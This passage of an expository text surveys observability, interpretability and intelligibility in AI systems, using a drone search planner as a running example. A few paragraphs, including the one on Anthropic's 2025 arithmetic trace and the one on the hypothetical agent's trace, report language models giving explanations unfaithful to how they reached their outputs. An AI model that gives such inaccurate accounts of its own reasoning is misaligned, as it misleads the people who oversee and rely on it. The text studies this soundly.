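Authors disagree on how to divide observability from predictability. Christoffersen and Woods include what the machine will do next under observability, while Johnson and colleagues treat it separately. MITRE's *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (2018), written to help engineers interview a system's future users, lists the automation's goals under both observability and predictability. It also treats observability broadly, as covering what people need to know about what the automation is doing "under the hood". In one example, from interviews with army staff about a planning tool, a staff member wanted to know whether the tool's travel times took account of units moving by road or cross-country. MITRE classes this under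 observability, although it concerns a method of calculation and would fit just as well under the reasoning level of the SAT model.

MITRE's list for directability is quite different, covering signs that the machine needs a new task, the priorities among tasks, and the functions that users are most likely to reassign. Observability and predictability overlap because both concern what people know about the machine, while directability concerns what they can do to it.

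### Logs, metrics and traces

In software, observability usually refers to the practice of adding code that reports what programs are doing while they run, and to the data this code produces. Engineers do this because a large online service may consist of hundreds of programs on many computers, and they can't halt it to look inside each time a page loads slowly. The data come in three main forms. A *log* is a list of events with the time of each, such as "14:02:10, wind sensor not responding". A *metric* is a number measured repeatedly, such as the average time taken to produce a plan. A *trace* follows one request through every program that handles it. If the drone operator asks for a plan, the trace might show 0.2 seconds in the weather service, 9 seconds in the route calculator and 0.1 seconds in the scoring network, so an engineer investigating a delay would start with the route calculator.

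Each program must pass on an identifier with the request so that the tracing system can assemble a trace. Bissig (2024), in a master's thesis, designed a framework of this kind using OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for collecting such data. The experts Bissig interviewed thought it made systems substantially more observable, but they saw difficulties in adding the reporting code and analysing the results. In benchmarks, it also slowed the programs down and used significantly more computing resources. Engineers therefore have to choose what to leave out of the record, as display designers do with a display.

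Software engineers often explain observability with the control-theory definition, according to *Data Availability Isn't Observability* (Hebert, 2024). They can seldom apply the rank test, because nobody has a short set of equations for a large service. Hebert, writing for Honeycomb, a company that sells observability software, argues that his industry confuses observability with having data available. He compares a painting cut into jigsaw pieces with an outline of the same painting. The pieces contain the whole picture, but someone who has never seen it will learn more from a glance at the outline. Hebert prefers a definition from cognitive systems engineering, the field of Christoffersen and Woods. That definition includes "the work needed to extract meaning from available data".

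His example comes from Honeycomb's own systems, where engineers had defined three separate alerts for incoming data, so a single failure could page someone three times or more. Many records also carried the names of internal pieces of code, which only people who knew that code could understand. Hebert proposed labelling the records by what the code did for the customer, such as "ingest", and keeping the technical names as extra detail. This would let more people interpret the data while keeping the amount about the same.

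Few of the tools draw openly on research about the people who use them. Surfing Complexity's *Why you can’t buy an observability solution off the shelf* (2023), a post on a software engineer's blog, argues that every observability tool contains an implicit model of how its users think and perceive. The post adds that cognitive systems engineering has studied this since the 1980s but is largely unknown in the technology industry.

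### Records of AI agents

Developers now use the same methods for AI agents built on language models. At each step, the model receives the task and the results so far and outputs an action, such as a web search, whose result is added to the input for the next step. A trace typically records the input and output text of each call to the model, each use of a tool, and the time and cost of every step. OpenTelemetry has published conventions for naming these steps, so that different monitoring tools can read the same trace. Traces are especially useful for agents because a language model can respond differently to the same request, so running the agent again may not reproduce the fault.

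Suppose the drone planner's developers replace its scoring network with a language-model agent. The agent requests a forecast, calls a route calculator, and writes "plan B avoids strong wind". The trace shows that the forecast was two hours old when the agent received it. It doesn't show whether the wind affected the recommendation, because the agent's sentence about wind is also an output and may be unfaithful. But the trace preserves the exact input, so the developers can repeat the earlier test of setting the wind to calm. Because the model's answers vary, they might run that step 20 times with the original forecast and 20 times with the calm one. If the agent recommends plan B 19 times out of 20 in both cases, the wind probably had little effect on the recommendation.

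Language models also show that Kalman's property can be very different from human understanding. In a typical model, the text so far and the model's weights determine the internal values at each step, so a developer who has both can recompute those values, apart from small rounding differences. The state is recoverable in that sense, but it is an enormous list of numbers that no one can read unaided. A customer who can only send text to the model over the internet doesn't have the weights, so they can't recover the numbers.

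### The three meanings applied to the planner

We can compare the three meanings using the simpler planner from earlier, whose score starts at 100 and loses 2 points per minute of flight and 10 per windy crossing. The state is the flight time and the number of windy crossings. Neither changes during the operator's half-minute, so every entry of A is zero. If the only output is the score, C = (−2, −10), setting aside the constant 100, and the rank is 1. A score of 64 could mean 18 minutes with no windy crossings, 13 minutes with one, 8 minutes with two, or 3 minutes with three. If the planner also outputs the flight time, the rank rises to 2. With a score of 64, an 18-minute flight accounts for all 36 lost points, so there are no windy crossings.

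A model can be simple enough to inspect, as the planner's rule was, without being observable in Kalman's sense, because observability depends on which numbers the model outputs. The extra number would not necessarily help the operator, who has only half a minute and needs it for more important work than solving for windy crossings. A map with the windy routes in red would be quicker to read, even without the flight times needed to recover the full state.

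The following designs each have one of the three properties and lack the other two.

| Design | State recoverable from the outputs | Operator can see the wind problem in time | Record available later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the scores and flight times to another program, shows the operator only the letter B, saves nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Colours windy routes red on the operator's map, outputs no numbers, saves nothing | No | Yes | No |
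| Shows the operator only the letter B, saves the score of each plan | No | No | Yes |

A good planner could easily have all three properties, but its developers would have to build in each one. The third design keeps a log, which many software engineers would count as a step towards observability. But an investigator who opened the log a month after a failed search would find only the number 64, and would not know which of the four possible flights it referred to.

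## Interpretability and explainability as properties of a model

A display can show only what someone can find out about the system behind it. Under the SAT model, the display should show the planner's reasons, which a designer can present as icons, colours or a short sentence. But if the developers don't know why their network preferred plan B, the designer must either leave the reason out or show a guess. AI researchers therefore tend to start with the model. They mostly use "interpretability" and "explainability" for properties of a model, or of a model combined with a method for explaining it.

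Some faults also become apparent only when someone examines the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as at lower risk. Asthma patients in the records had died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. The model's predictions for these patients would therefore have looked accurate when tested on further records, and even a clear display of the risk scores would have passed the error on to doctors. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients could have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

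### Rules that people could read

Early machine learning researchers expected programs to produce knowledge that people could use. Ryszard Michalski, one of the field's founders, wanted learning programs to write descriptions close to those a human expert might produce. A program can find endless hypotheses that fit its data, so it needs a criterion for choosing among them. As *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports, Michalski noted in 1983 that this criterion was typically simplicity, which in practice usually meant a short description.

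Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, went further in 1988 and set three criteria, listed in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018). A *weak* learner predicts better as it receives more data. A *strong* learner also outputs what it has learned in symbolic form. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches its hypothesis to a user, who then performs better than someone who studied only the training data. The drone planner's network is a weak learner. A program that printed the planner's short sum would be a strong learner. It would be ultra-strong only if it helped operators judge new search plans better than colleagues who had studied old mission records instead.

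According to *Ultra-strong machine learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), definitions of machine learning from the 1990s kept predictive accuracy and dropped comprehensibility because only accuracy was easy to measure. The paper proposed a way to measure comprehensibility too. As described in *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020), people study a rule briefly and then, without seeing it, use it to classify new cases. Their mean accuracy is the rule's comprehensibility for that population. If ten operators each classify 20 plans and get 170 of the 200 right, the rule scores 0.85 for operators, though it might score lower for trainees.

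In one experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, participants couldn't learn a relational concept from examples but could correctly apply the definition that a learning program had found. The researchers also found that rules were harder to understand if they contained symbols without meaningful names, so even a short rule can be unclear. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) revives Michie's highest criterion and applies it to programs that make scientific discoveries. Language models can write persuasive explanations that misrepresent the basis of their conclusions, and a test of whether people can use what they have learned is harder to pass by persuasion alone.

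### MYCIN's rule traces

Expert systems were the first AI programs to give long explanations of their reasoning, although they didn't usually learn their rules. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections using rules supplied by human experts. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by the project's members, traces its explanations to a debugging aid. MYCIN asked each question in order to apply a rule, and Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule as LISP code. The team realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor, and Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added HOW.

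Scott, Clancey and colleagues give an example in *Methods for Generating Explanations* in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, the program lists what it has already established about the organism, such as its rod shape. It then prints the rule it is trying: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence, weighted 0.8, that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY shows the larger goal of identifying the organism. HOW shows where an established fact came from, which may be another rule or the doctor's earlier answer.

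MYCIN could do this because it kept a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. The rules used only about 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English. Its answers were faithful by design because they came from the record of the rules it had used.

The program could not explain decisions based on knowledge that was not written as rules. William Clancey studied how to move its method for choosing drugs out of ordinary LISP code and into rules, so that the explanation routines could use it. The drug dose calculations were too mathematical for rules, and the team had to adapt their code specially. This is good evidence for the AI researchers' view, since the same screen could explain one decision and not another depending on how the programmers had represented the knowledge.

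But a faithful trace of the rules was often not enough to explain a conclusion, because the rules seldom included the medical mechanism that linked it to the conditions. A doctor who knew the mechanism needed only a reminder, but a student who asked why it mattered where the patient fell ill would get the rule without the reason behind it. MYCIN also misinterpreted users' questions, because a simple question could have four or five meanings depending on what the user already knew.

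### Lipton's division

By 2016 the most successful models no longer contained explicit rules that could be printed, and researchers were calling models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton argued that the word covered several distinct ideas and divided them into *transparency*, which concerns how a model works, and *post hoc interpretability*, which concerns what else people can learn from a model, even if its mechanism remains obscure.

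Lipton's transparency has three forms, which we can see in the planner's simple rule. With t for minutes of flight and w for the number of drones that must cross strong wind, the score is a linear formula with three terms:

S = 100 − 2t − 10w

*Simulatability* means that a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. Here that takes two subtractions: 12 minutes and two windy crossings give plan A its 56, and 18 minutes with no windy crossings give plan B its 64. There is no standard procedure for measuring simulatability, but *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured it by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counting the correct answers.

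*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Here the 2 is the penalty for each minute and the 10 is the penalty for a windy crossing.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure that trains the model. Training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which have many layers of calculation.

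A model can have one of these properties without another. If the formula had 400 terms, each with a plain meaning, it would be decomposable, but no operator could calculate it in half a minute. If it had only three terms but one was "component 7 of the compressed weather data", the operator could do the calculation without knowing what that term meant. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), instead rank the three properties so that every simulatable model is also decomposable.

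Lipton rejects the common belief that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. A huge linear model may be harder to follow than a compact network. Even a clearly labelled weight can mislead, because its sign may depend on which other inputs the model includes. If flu vaccines go mainly to people at high risk, a model may link vaccination to a higher risk of flu when it leaves out age and immune problems, and to a lower risk when it includes them.

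Researchers still use this division, but they don't always define its terms the same way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts all three forms, but describes algorithmic transparency as openness of the mathematics that leads from input to output. A network with published weights would arguably meet this definition, since anyone can check its arithmetic, but it would not meet Lipton's, which is about training.

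Post hoc interpretability includes written reasons, pictures of what a network responds to, and lists of similar past cases. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this way, because the processes by which we decide may differ from those by which we explain. Post hoc methods also let developers keep an accurate model that nobody can follow, but developers may end up optimising explanations to satisfy their audience. Lipton compares this with college admissions, where officials' explanations citing virtues such as "leadership" have often disguised discrimination.

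### Definitions that include the user

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms" to a human. This definition covers both the planner's formula and a separate program that describes the network, so it barely distinguishes interpretability from explainability. It also makes interpretability depend on who the human is, so a model may be interpretable to its developer but not to the operator.

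Doshi-Velez and Kim think people need interpretability when the problem statement is *incomplete*. Suppose the developers trained the planner to find boats quickly and forgot to penalise flying low over swimmers. No accuracy figure would reveal the omission, because the developers never had the computer count low flights. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which engineers can often quantify. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations if the stakes are low or long use has shown that a system works. One of their examples is aircraft collision avoidance, which they describe as working without human intervention. Human factors researchers might object, since airline pilots commonly fly the avoidance manoeuvre themselves and have to trust the instruction at once.

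Ideally, Doshi-Velez and Kim would test interpretability by having real users do their real work. A less demanding test gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation. The least demanding test uses no people and relies on a stand-in measure, such as the number of rules in a model. They consider this last test most appropriate when earlier experiments with people support the measure, but they also accept it when a method is at an early stage or when experiments on people would be unethical.

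DARPA's Explainable AI programme also focused on the user. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) date its planning to 2015 and its research to 2017–2021. The programme's official page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, says it aimed to produce more explainable models that still predict well, and to enable people to understand, appropriately trust and manage them. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) say the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it planned to use effective explanations to help people understand AI, and because it was interested in the psychology of explanation.

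The programme had three technical strategies. *Deep explanation* would change a neural network so that it learned more meaningful internal features, or add a second network to write explanations. *Interpretable models* would learn a structure that people could follow, such as a list of rules. *Model induction* would probe an opaque model from outside and infer an approximate model that people could understand. Gunning and Aha wanted experiments to test whether the results helped users, since no automatic score could show that.

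In practice, much of the work explained single decisions by deep networks after the fact, as *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) observed while the programme was still running. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, one of the programme's teams, drew lessons that support both sides of the argument about where to start. They found that many AI agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and hard to explain, so a better interface could not have fixed them. They also found that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often held on to them, a problem that work on the model alone won't solve.

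### A stand-in that agrees on 90 plans in 100

To apply model induction to the drone planner, the developers feed several hundred old plans to the network and record its scores. They then choose the values of a, b and c that bring the formula S = a − bt − cw as close as possible to those scores. Suppose the best fit is S = 100 − 2t − 10w, the same formula as before. The network still makes the recommendations, but the developers now use the formula as an approximation of the network to explain them.

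To check the stand-in, they run both models on 100 new plans and count a score of 60 or more as "accept" and anything lower as "reject". The two models give the same result on 90 plans. Whether that is high depends on how varied the results are. If the network accepts 80 of the plans, a stand-in that accepted every plan would match it on 80 without explaining anything.

It also matters where the disagreements fall. Suppose the network rejects any plan that includes a drone with a low battery, which the stand-in cannot do because it has no term for batteries. The results might look like this:

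| Type of plan | Network | Stand-in | Number of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries normal | Accept | Accept | 80 |
| Batteries normal | Reject | Reject | 8 |
| A battery low | Reject | Reject | 2 |
| A battery low | Reject | Accept | 10 |

One of the ten disagreements might be over a ten-minute flight with one windy crossing. The stand-in scores it 100 − 20 − 10 = 70 and accepts it, but the network rejects it. An operator who asks why the network rejected it will get the stand-in's explanation that the flight is short and mostly calm, which is a reason to accept it.

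The developers can catch these ten by running both models on every plan and withholding the explanation when their verdicts differ. This check misses the two low-battery plans that both models reject, where the stand-in attributes the rejection to wind and flight time instead of the battery. Operators are likely to want reasons mainly when the planner rejects something. The network rejects 20 plans, and the stand-in gives the wrong verdict for ten of those and the wrong reason for two. It therefore explains at most eight of the 20 rejections (40 per cent) correctly, although the two models agree on 90 per cent of all plans.

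Plan A could be one of the misleading agreements, since its fourth drone has a low battery and both models score the plan 56. The earlier test with calm wind would show this, because the stand-in's score would rise to 76 while the network's stayed at 56.

### Rudin's case for inspectable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers shouldn't put people in this position when a decision could seriously harm someone. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, people can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the model either. If the stand-in matched the network completely, developers could use the stand-in and wouldn't need the network. As long as they still need the network, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.

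Rudin's more serious objection is that a stand-in can match the original model's outputs while relying on different information. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model could use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never did. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

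An explanation can also be accurate but give too little information. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, and the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it interprets them.

Rudin's alternative is to build an inspectable model from the start. In her experience, simple and complex models perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as ages and numbers of arrests. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team improved performance much more by reading the models to find mistakes in the data and correcting them. Many engineers assume that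 inspectable models are less accurate, and Gunning and Aha drew a graph of this supposed trade-off. Rudin objects that the version in DARPA's call for proposals was not based on data.

Her main example is a model from CORELS, a program that learns short lists of rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, this did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A longer form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

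CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules with 35 per cent errors costs 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38. A list of ten rules with 33 per cent errors costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, so the program prefers the shorter list. Finding the best list is hard in general because there are so many candidates, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute. Rudin proposes that governments might ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an inspectable model performs equally well.

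### Replies to Rudin

The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for explanations that try to copy a whole model, but not for more modest statements. For example, "With calm wind, the network would still score plan A at 56" can be true, and the developers can check it by running the network. It is incomplete, but so are most true explanations. Rudin's reply is that users can seldom learn from such statements how to add information of their own. An operator who has the formula and learns that the wind has dropped for one drone can add 10 points. A single true statement about the network doesn't provide a general method for making such adjustments.

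Post hoc explanations can also help developers find faults. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on images from one type of machine. She grants that even an explanation of the opaque model would have exposed this. A saliency map that highlights a printed word is useful to a developer even if it leaves out nearly everything else about the network.

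Whether a model must lose accuracy to be interpretable depends heavily on the task. Rudin's best evidence that it need not comes from tabular data with meaningful features, and she acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Lipton had already warned that doctors' wish for transparent models might conflict with the larger aim of improving health care. The DARPA programme began by assuming a trade-off, but its managers later reported evidence that training a system to explain itself could improve its performance.

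In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) extend Rudin's side of the argument to language. They built language models that met their conditions for interpretability and matched equivalent opaque models, and they conclude that the trade-off is "an artefact of model design". For the planner, their conditions would require "low battery" to mean the same to the model as to the operator, the score to depend only on such shared concepts, and the combination of concepts to be simple enough for the operator to reason about. They compared their models with equivalent ones, so the result doesn't yet show that developers could build the most powerful commercial systems this way.

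Rudin notes that the documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could understand the model if its owner published it. If so, COMPAS is opaque to judges because it is secret, not because it is complex. A law requiring inspectable models would do little for a defendant if the company could still keep its model secret.

Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can follow directly and "explainable" for opaque models with a second model added to explain them, but many authors don't keep to this distinction. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, says that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow "even for us".

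### The call to move beyond explainable AI

In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust with post hoc explanations of complex models. Their definition of explainable AI includes Rudin's dilemma that either the explanatory model is unfaithful to the original, or nobody knows whether it is faithful. They also cite a study by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which gave shallow explanations and did little to help users make sense of the AI.

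Instead of such explanations, they want qualified experts to check AI outputs against established knowledge and real results. Users could then rely on a system because of its tested performance, without needing an explanation of how it works internally. This resembles the drone operator who checks plan B on a map rather than asking how the planner chose it.

Verification works best when experts know what to look for. Checking the pneumonia model against past deaths would have confirmed its mistake about asthma. A doctor could have found the mistake by comparing the model's risk scores for two patients who differed only in having asthma, but only after thinking to test for it. Someone reading an inspectable model would have seen that asthma lowered the risk score without having to suspect it first. Afroogh and colleagues don't reject inspectable models, and they accept technical study of a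 model's internals as long as researchers don't present it as an explanation of the outside world.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers who study large language models often use "interpretability" in an even narrower sense, to mean *mechanistic interpretability*. This is the attempt to reverse engineer a trained network, which Afroogh and colleagues describe as identifying how its components work together to implement algorithms. Michie wanted a learner to teach its users, and Rudin wants developers to choose models that people can follow. Mechanistic researchers instead take an opaque network as it is and try to work out what it computes, mainly for an audience of other researchers.

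A common method is to change values inside the network. A researcher who suspects that one group of internal values in the drone planner represents wind could score plan A twice, once with strong wind and once with calm, then repeat the windy run with those values replaced by the ones from the calm run. If the score changes to its calm level, the values carry the information about wind that the network uses. If the score stays the same, either the values don't matter to it or other parts of the network make up for them.

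Researchers first have to decide which internal values to examine, which is hard because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. One solution is to train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the internal values as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature may then correspond to something recognisable, such as low batteries. But like the stand-in model, the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and what it leaves out may matter.

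In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used related methods to trace how one of the company's language models added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The trace showed that this explanation was unfaithful, although it would have seemed plausible to a user who saw it on a display. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

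As of 2026, interpretability research can identify some of what a network computes, but researchers have no agreed standard for judging the results. Barbiero and colleagues describe the research as fragmented, with inconsistent evaluations and methods that are difficult to compare or reproduce. Afroogh and colleagues add that a mechanistic account may be complex. For example, a fully correct account of the planner's wind calculation could include hundreds of features, and the operator would still need someone to turn it into a line on the screen.

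## Intelligibility as a relation between a system and its user

A list of every feature behind the planner's wind calculation could satisfy a researcher but be useless to the operator. Many researchers in HCI and the social sciences conclude from such cases that a system is understandable only to someone, for some purpose. On this view, calling a system intelligible without saying to whom and for what is like calling a place nearby without saying what it is near.

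### Visible controls and conceptual models

Interface designers came to this view partly through household objects. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), the revised edition of a 1988 book, Norman recalls a London hotel sink that he couldn't empty. He looked for a control and tried to lift the stopper with a spoon, then asked at the front desk and was told to push the stopper down. The mechanism was simple and visible, but a guest couldn't tell how to use it.

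One remedy is to make the controls visible. But according to Kairos' review of an earlier edition of *Design of Everyday Things*, Norman wanted only the right things to be visible, because devices such as video recorders can intimidate people by displaying too many features.

Visible controls show people what they can do with a device. Norman thinks that to understand it, they also need a conceptual model, an idea of how it works. The designer has one but is not there when people use the device, so they have to build their own mental models from what they can see and try out. Two people who start with different knowledge may therefore form different models of the same device.

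Norman also gave designers the term *affordance*, which he took from the psychologist J. J. Gibson. It means what a particular person can do with a particular object. A chair affords lifting to a strong adult but not to a small child, so an affordance is a relationship between the person and the chair, not a property of the chair. Chen and colleagues define agent transparency by how well an interface affords an operator's comprehension. If they mean "afford" in Norman's sense, whether an interface is transparent depends on who the operator is.

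The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen turned similar ideas into a checklist in 1994. Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics* summarises the first rule, *visibility of system status*, as keeping users informed about what is going on through appropriate and timely feedback. The second is to use the users' own language rather than internal jargon. If the drone planner's screen showed "ensemble spread 0.31" as soon as the forecast became uncertain, it would arguably satisfy the first rule but break the second. "Wind forecast uncertain" would satisfy both for most operators, although a meteorologist might prefer the number.

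### Systems that act on what they sense

*Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) recounts how, by the late 1990s, cheap sensors and mobile devices had encouraged research on *context-aware* systems. These systems detect what is happening around them and act on it without waiting for a command. One forwarded people's phone calls to whichever office they had walked into. Users now needed to know what a system had detected as well as which buttons to press.

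Bellotti and Edwards's *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001) argues that sensors can't detect much of what matters to people. An air conditioner can measure a room's temperature but not whether the room is too hot, because someone who has just been jogging may want it cooler than usual. People therefore have to make such decisions themselves, which they can do only if they understand what the system is doing. Bellotti and Edwards call a system intelligible if it can show people what information it has, where that information came from, and how it is acting on it.

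Their example is a thermostat that displays its target temperature. If the room is hot and the target is reasonable, the user can infer that the cooling has failed. The display gives no information about compressors or refrigerant, but it is enough for someone who roughly knows what a thermostat does and wants to decide whether to call a repairer.

The requirement to show where information came from affects how programmers build a system's components. Bellotti and Edwards were responding to a proposal to build context-aware applications from ready-made components, with sensing and inference kept separate from the application. If the drone planner receives only the words "strong wind" from a separate weather component, its screen can report strong wind but not that the reading came from a sensor that froze ten minutes ago. Designers may therefore have to change the weather component to make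 the planner intelligible.

*Accountability*, their second requirement, concerns people's responsibility to each other. A system that lets users affect one another should show who is doing what. Bellotti and Edwards describe a research system that recorded people's movements around an office. One of them discovered that it had been tracking her before she volunteered to use it.

They also tie intelligibility to control, and suggest that the right kind of control depends on how sure the system can be of what the user wants. When doubt is slight, the system can act and offer an easy way to correct the result. When doubt is significant, it should ask for confirmation, and when it has no real basis for guessing, it should offer a choice. The drone planner would launch plan B with a recall button in the first case, propose plan B and wait in the second, and show both plans without a recommendation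 in the third. The operator needs different information in each case, such as what the drones are doing in the first and how the plans compare in the third.

Bellotti and Edwards also predicted that systems relying heavily on machine interpretation of simple data about people were "destined to fail". That was too pessimistic, since language models now often work out what a user wants from a vague request. But they still sometimes guess wrong, and a user who can't see what the system has assumed will find the mistake harder to notice.

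### Five questions for the drone planner

Brian Lim and Anind Dey made intelligibility more specific by sorting explanations according to the question each answers. Their work on context-aware applications used up to eight types of question. The table below applies five of them to the planner, using its formula, 100 − 2t − 10w.

| Type | The operator's question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | What does the planner recommend? | Plan B, which scores 64 against plan A's 56 |
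| Why | Why does it recommend plan B? | Plan B loses 36 points for 18 minutes of flight and none for wind, which leaves it with the higher score |
| Why not | Why doesn't it recommend plan A? | Plan A saves 12 points by being six minutes shorter, but loses 20 for its two windy crossings |
| What if | What if strong wind reached one of plan B's drones? | Plan B would fall to 54, and the planner would recommend plan A |
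| How to | How could plan A win? | Shorten its flight to under 8 minutes, or keep one of its drones out of the wind |

A user asks a *what if* question to learn what result a change would have, and a *how to* question to learn what change would produce a desired result. An operator deciding whether to wait for better weather needs to ask a *what if* question, while a colleague who wants to send the drones across open water, perhaps because a witness saw the boat there, needs to ask a *how to* question.

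For the scoring network, some of these questions would be much easier to answer than others. The developers could answer *what if* by changing the wind input and running the network again, and *how to* by trying many changes until the recommendation switched. To answer *why*, they would probably need a post hoc explanation, which might be unfaithful. The planner can therefore be intelligible to someone who wants to test possible changes but not to someone who wants to know why it made a recommendation.

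### Why plan B rather than what?

The best-known case for basing explainable AI on human explanation is Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019). Miller, who is not the Miller who proposed delegation, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although experts on a model are badly placed to judge what would help a lay user. He defined interpretability as how well a human could understand a decision "in the given context", so it depends on the person and the situation.

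Miller's main finding is that explanations are *contrastive*. When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened rather than something else they had in mind, which he calls the foil. In his example, a program labels a picture of an arthropod as a spider. If a user asks why it isn't a beetle, a good answer is that it has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user asks why it isn't an octopus, the number of legs doesn't help because an octopus also has eight limbs, so the answer is that the program only classifies arthropods.

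The drone planner chose plan B rather than plan A because of wind. Suppose there is also a plan C, which follows the sheltered shore in the other direction and takes 21 minutes. Plan C scores 100 − 42 = 58, which is lower than plan B's score entirely because of flight time. An operator who had expected plan C would learn nothing useful from "plan B avoids strong wind", even though the statement is true. A designer who wants to give a one-line explanation has to guess which alternative the operator has in mind, or let the operator choose it.

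Contrastive explanations are also easier to give. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and others, points out that they need to cover only the differences between two cases. If plans A and B use the same model of drone, the explanation can omit how its motors affect the score.

Miller also found that explanations are *selected*. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes, and cognitive biases influence which ones they pick. They also find statistics unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause is given too. "Plans like B succeeded in 80 per cent of past searches" may help the operator decide whether to accept plan B, but it doesn't explain why such plans succeed.

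Finally, explanations are *social*. They pass knowledge from one party to another, so a good explainer considers what the listener already believes. An experienced operator may need to hear only "two windy crossings", while a trainee may first have to learn that the planner penalises windy crossings.

Most of the research Miller surveys is about how people explain everyday events to each other, and he argues that people will expect much the same from machines. That is plausible, but a short, contrastive explanation can still be unfaithful to how the system reached its output. Miller's criteria help a designer choose which true reasons to give, but developers must first establish which reasons are true.

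### In the mind of the beholder

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, build the audience into the definition itself. They define explainability as "insights that lead to understanding" and summarise it in a formula:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The formula is shorthand for a process in which a person uses what they already know to reason about transparent information from the system, and so reaches an understanding. If any part is missing, there is no explainability. The planner's sum is transparent information, but an operator who doesn't know that *w* stands for windy crossings lacks the background knowledge to use it.

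Sokol and Flach reject a strict division between black boxes and understandable models. They describe a spectrum that depends on the system, the person and the purpose. They borrow a distinction between a *functional* mental model, which is enough to use something, and a *structural* one, which covers how and why it works. A person with a functional model of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the lamp, which is all most people need to know to light a room. An electrician has a structural model, which also applies to other circuits.

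Sokol and Flach don't accept that a system is understandable whenever its users feel that they understand it, though the phrase "in the mind of the beholder" might suggest this. They cite the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to believe that they understand things better than they do, and propose testing users with questions, as teachers test pupils. An operator who is sure of understanding the planner but wrongly predicts its choices would fail such a test.

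### Whose transparency?

Much of this work assumes that a user wants to understand an output. Recent HCI research examines who gets to understand a system and what they can do about it, and treats technical explanation as only one part of transparency.

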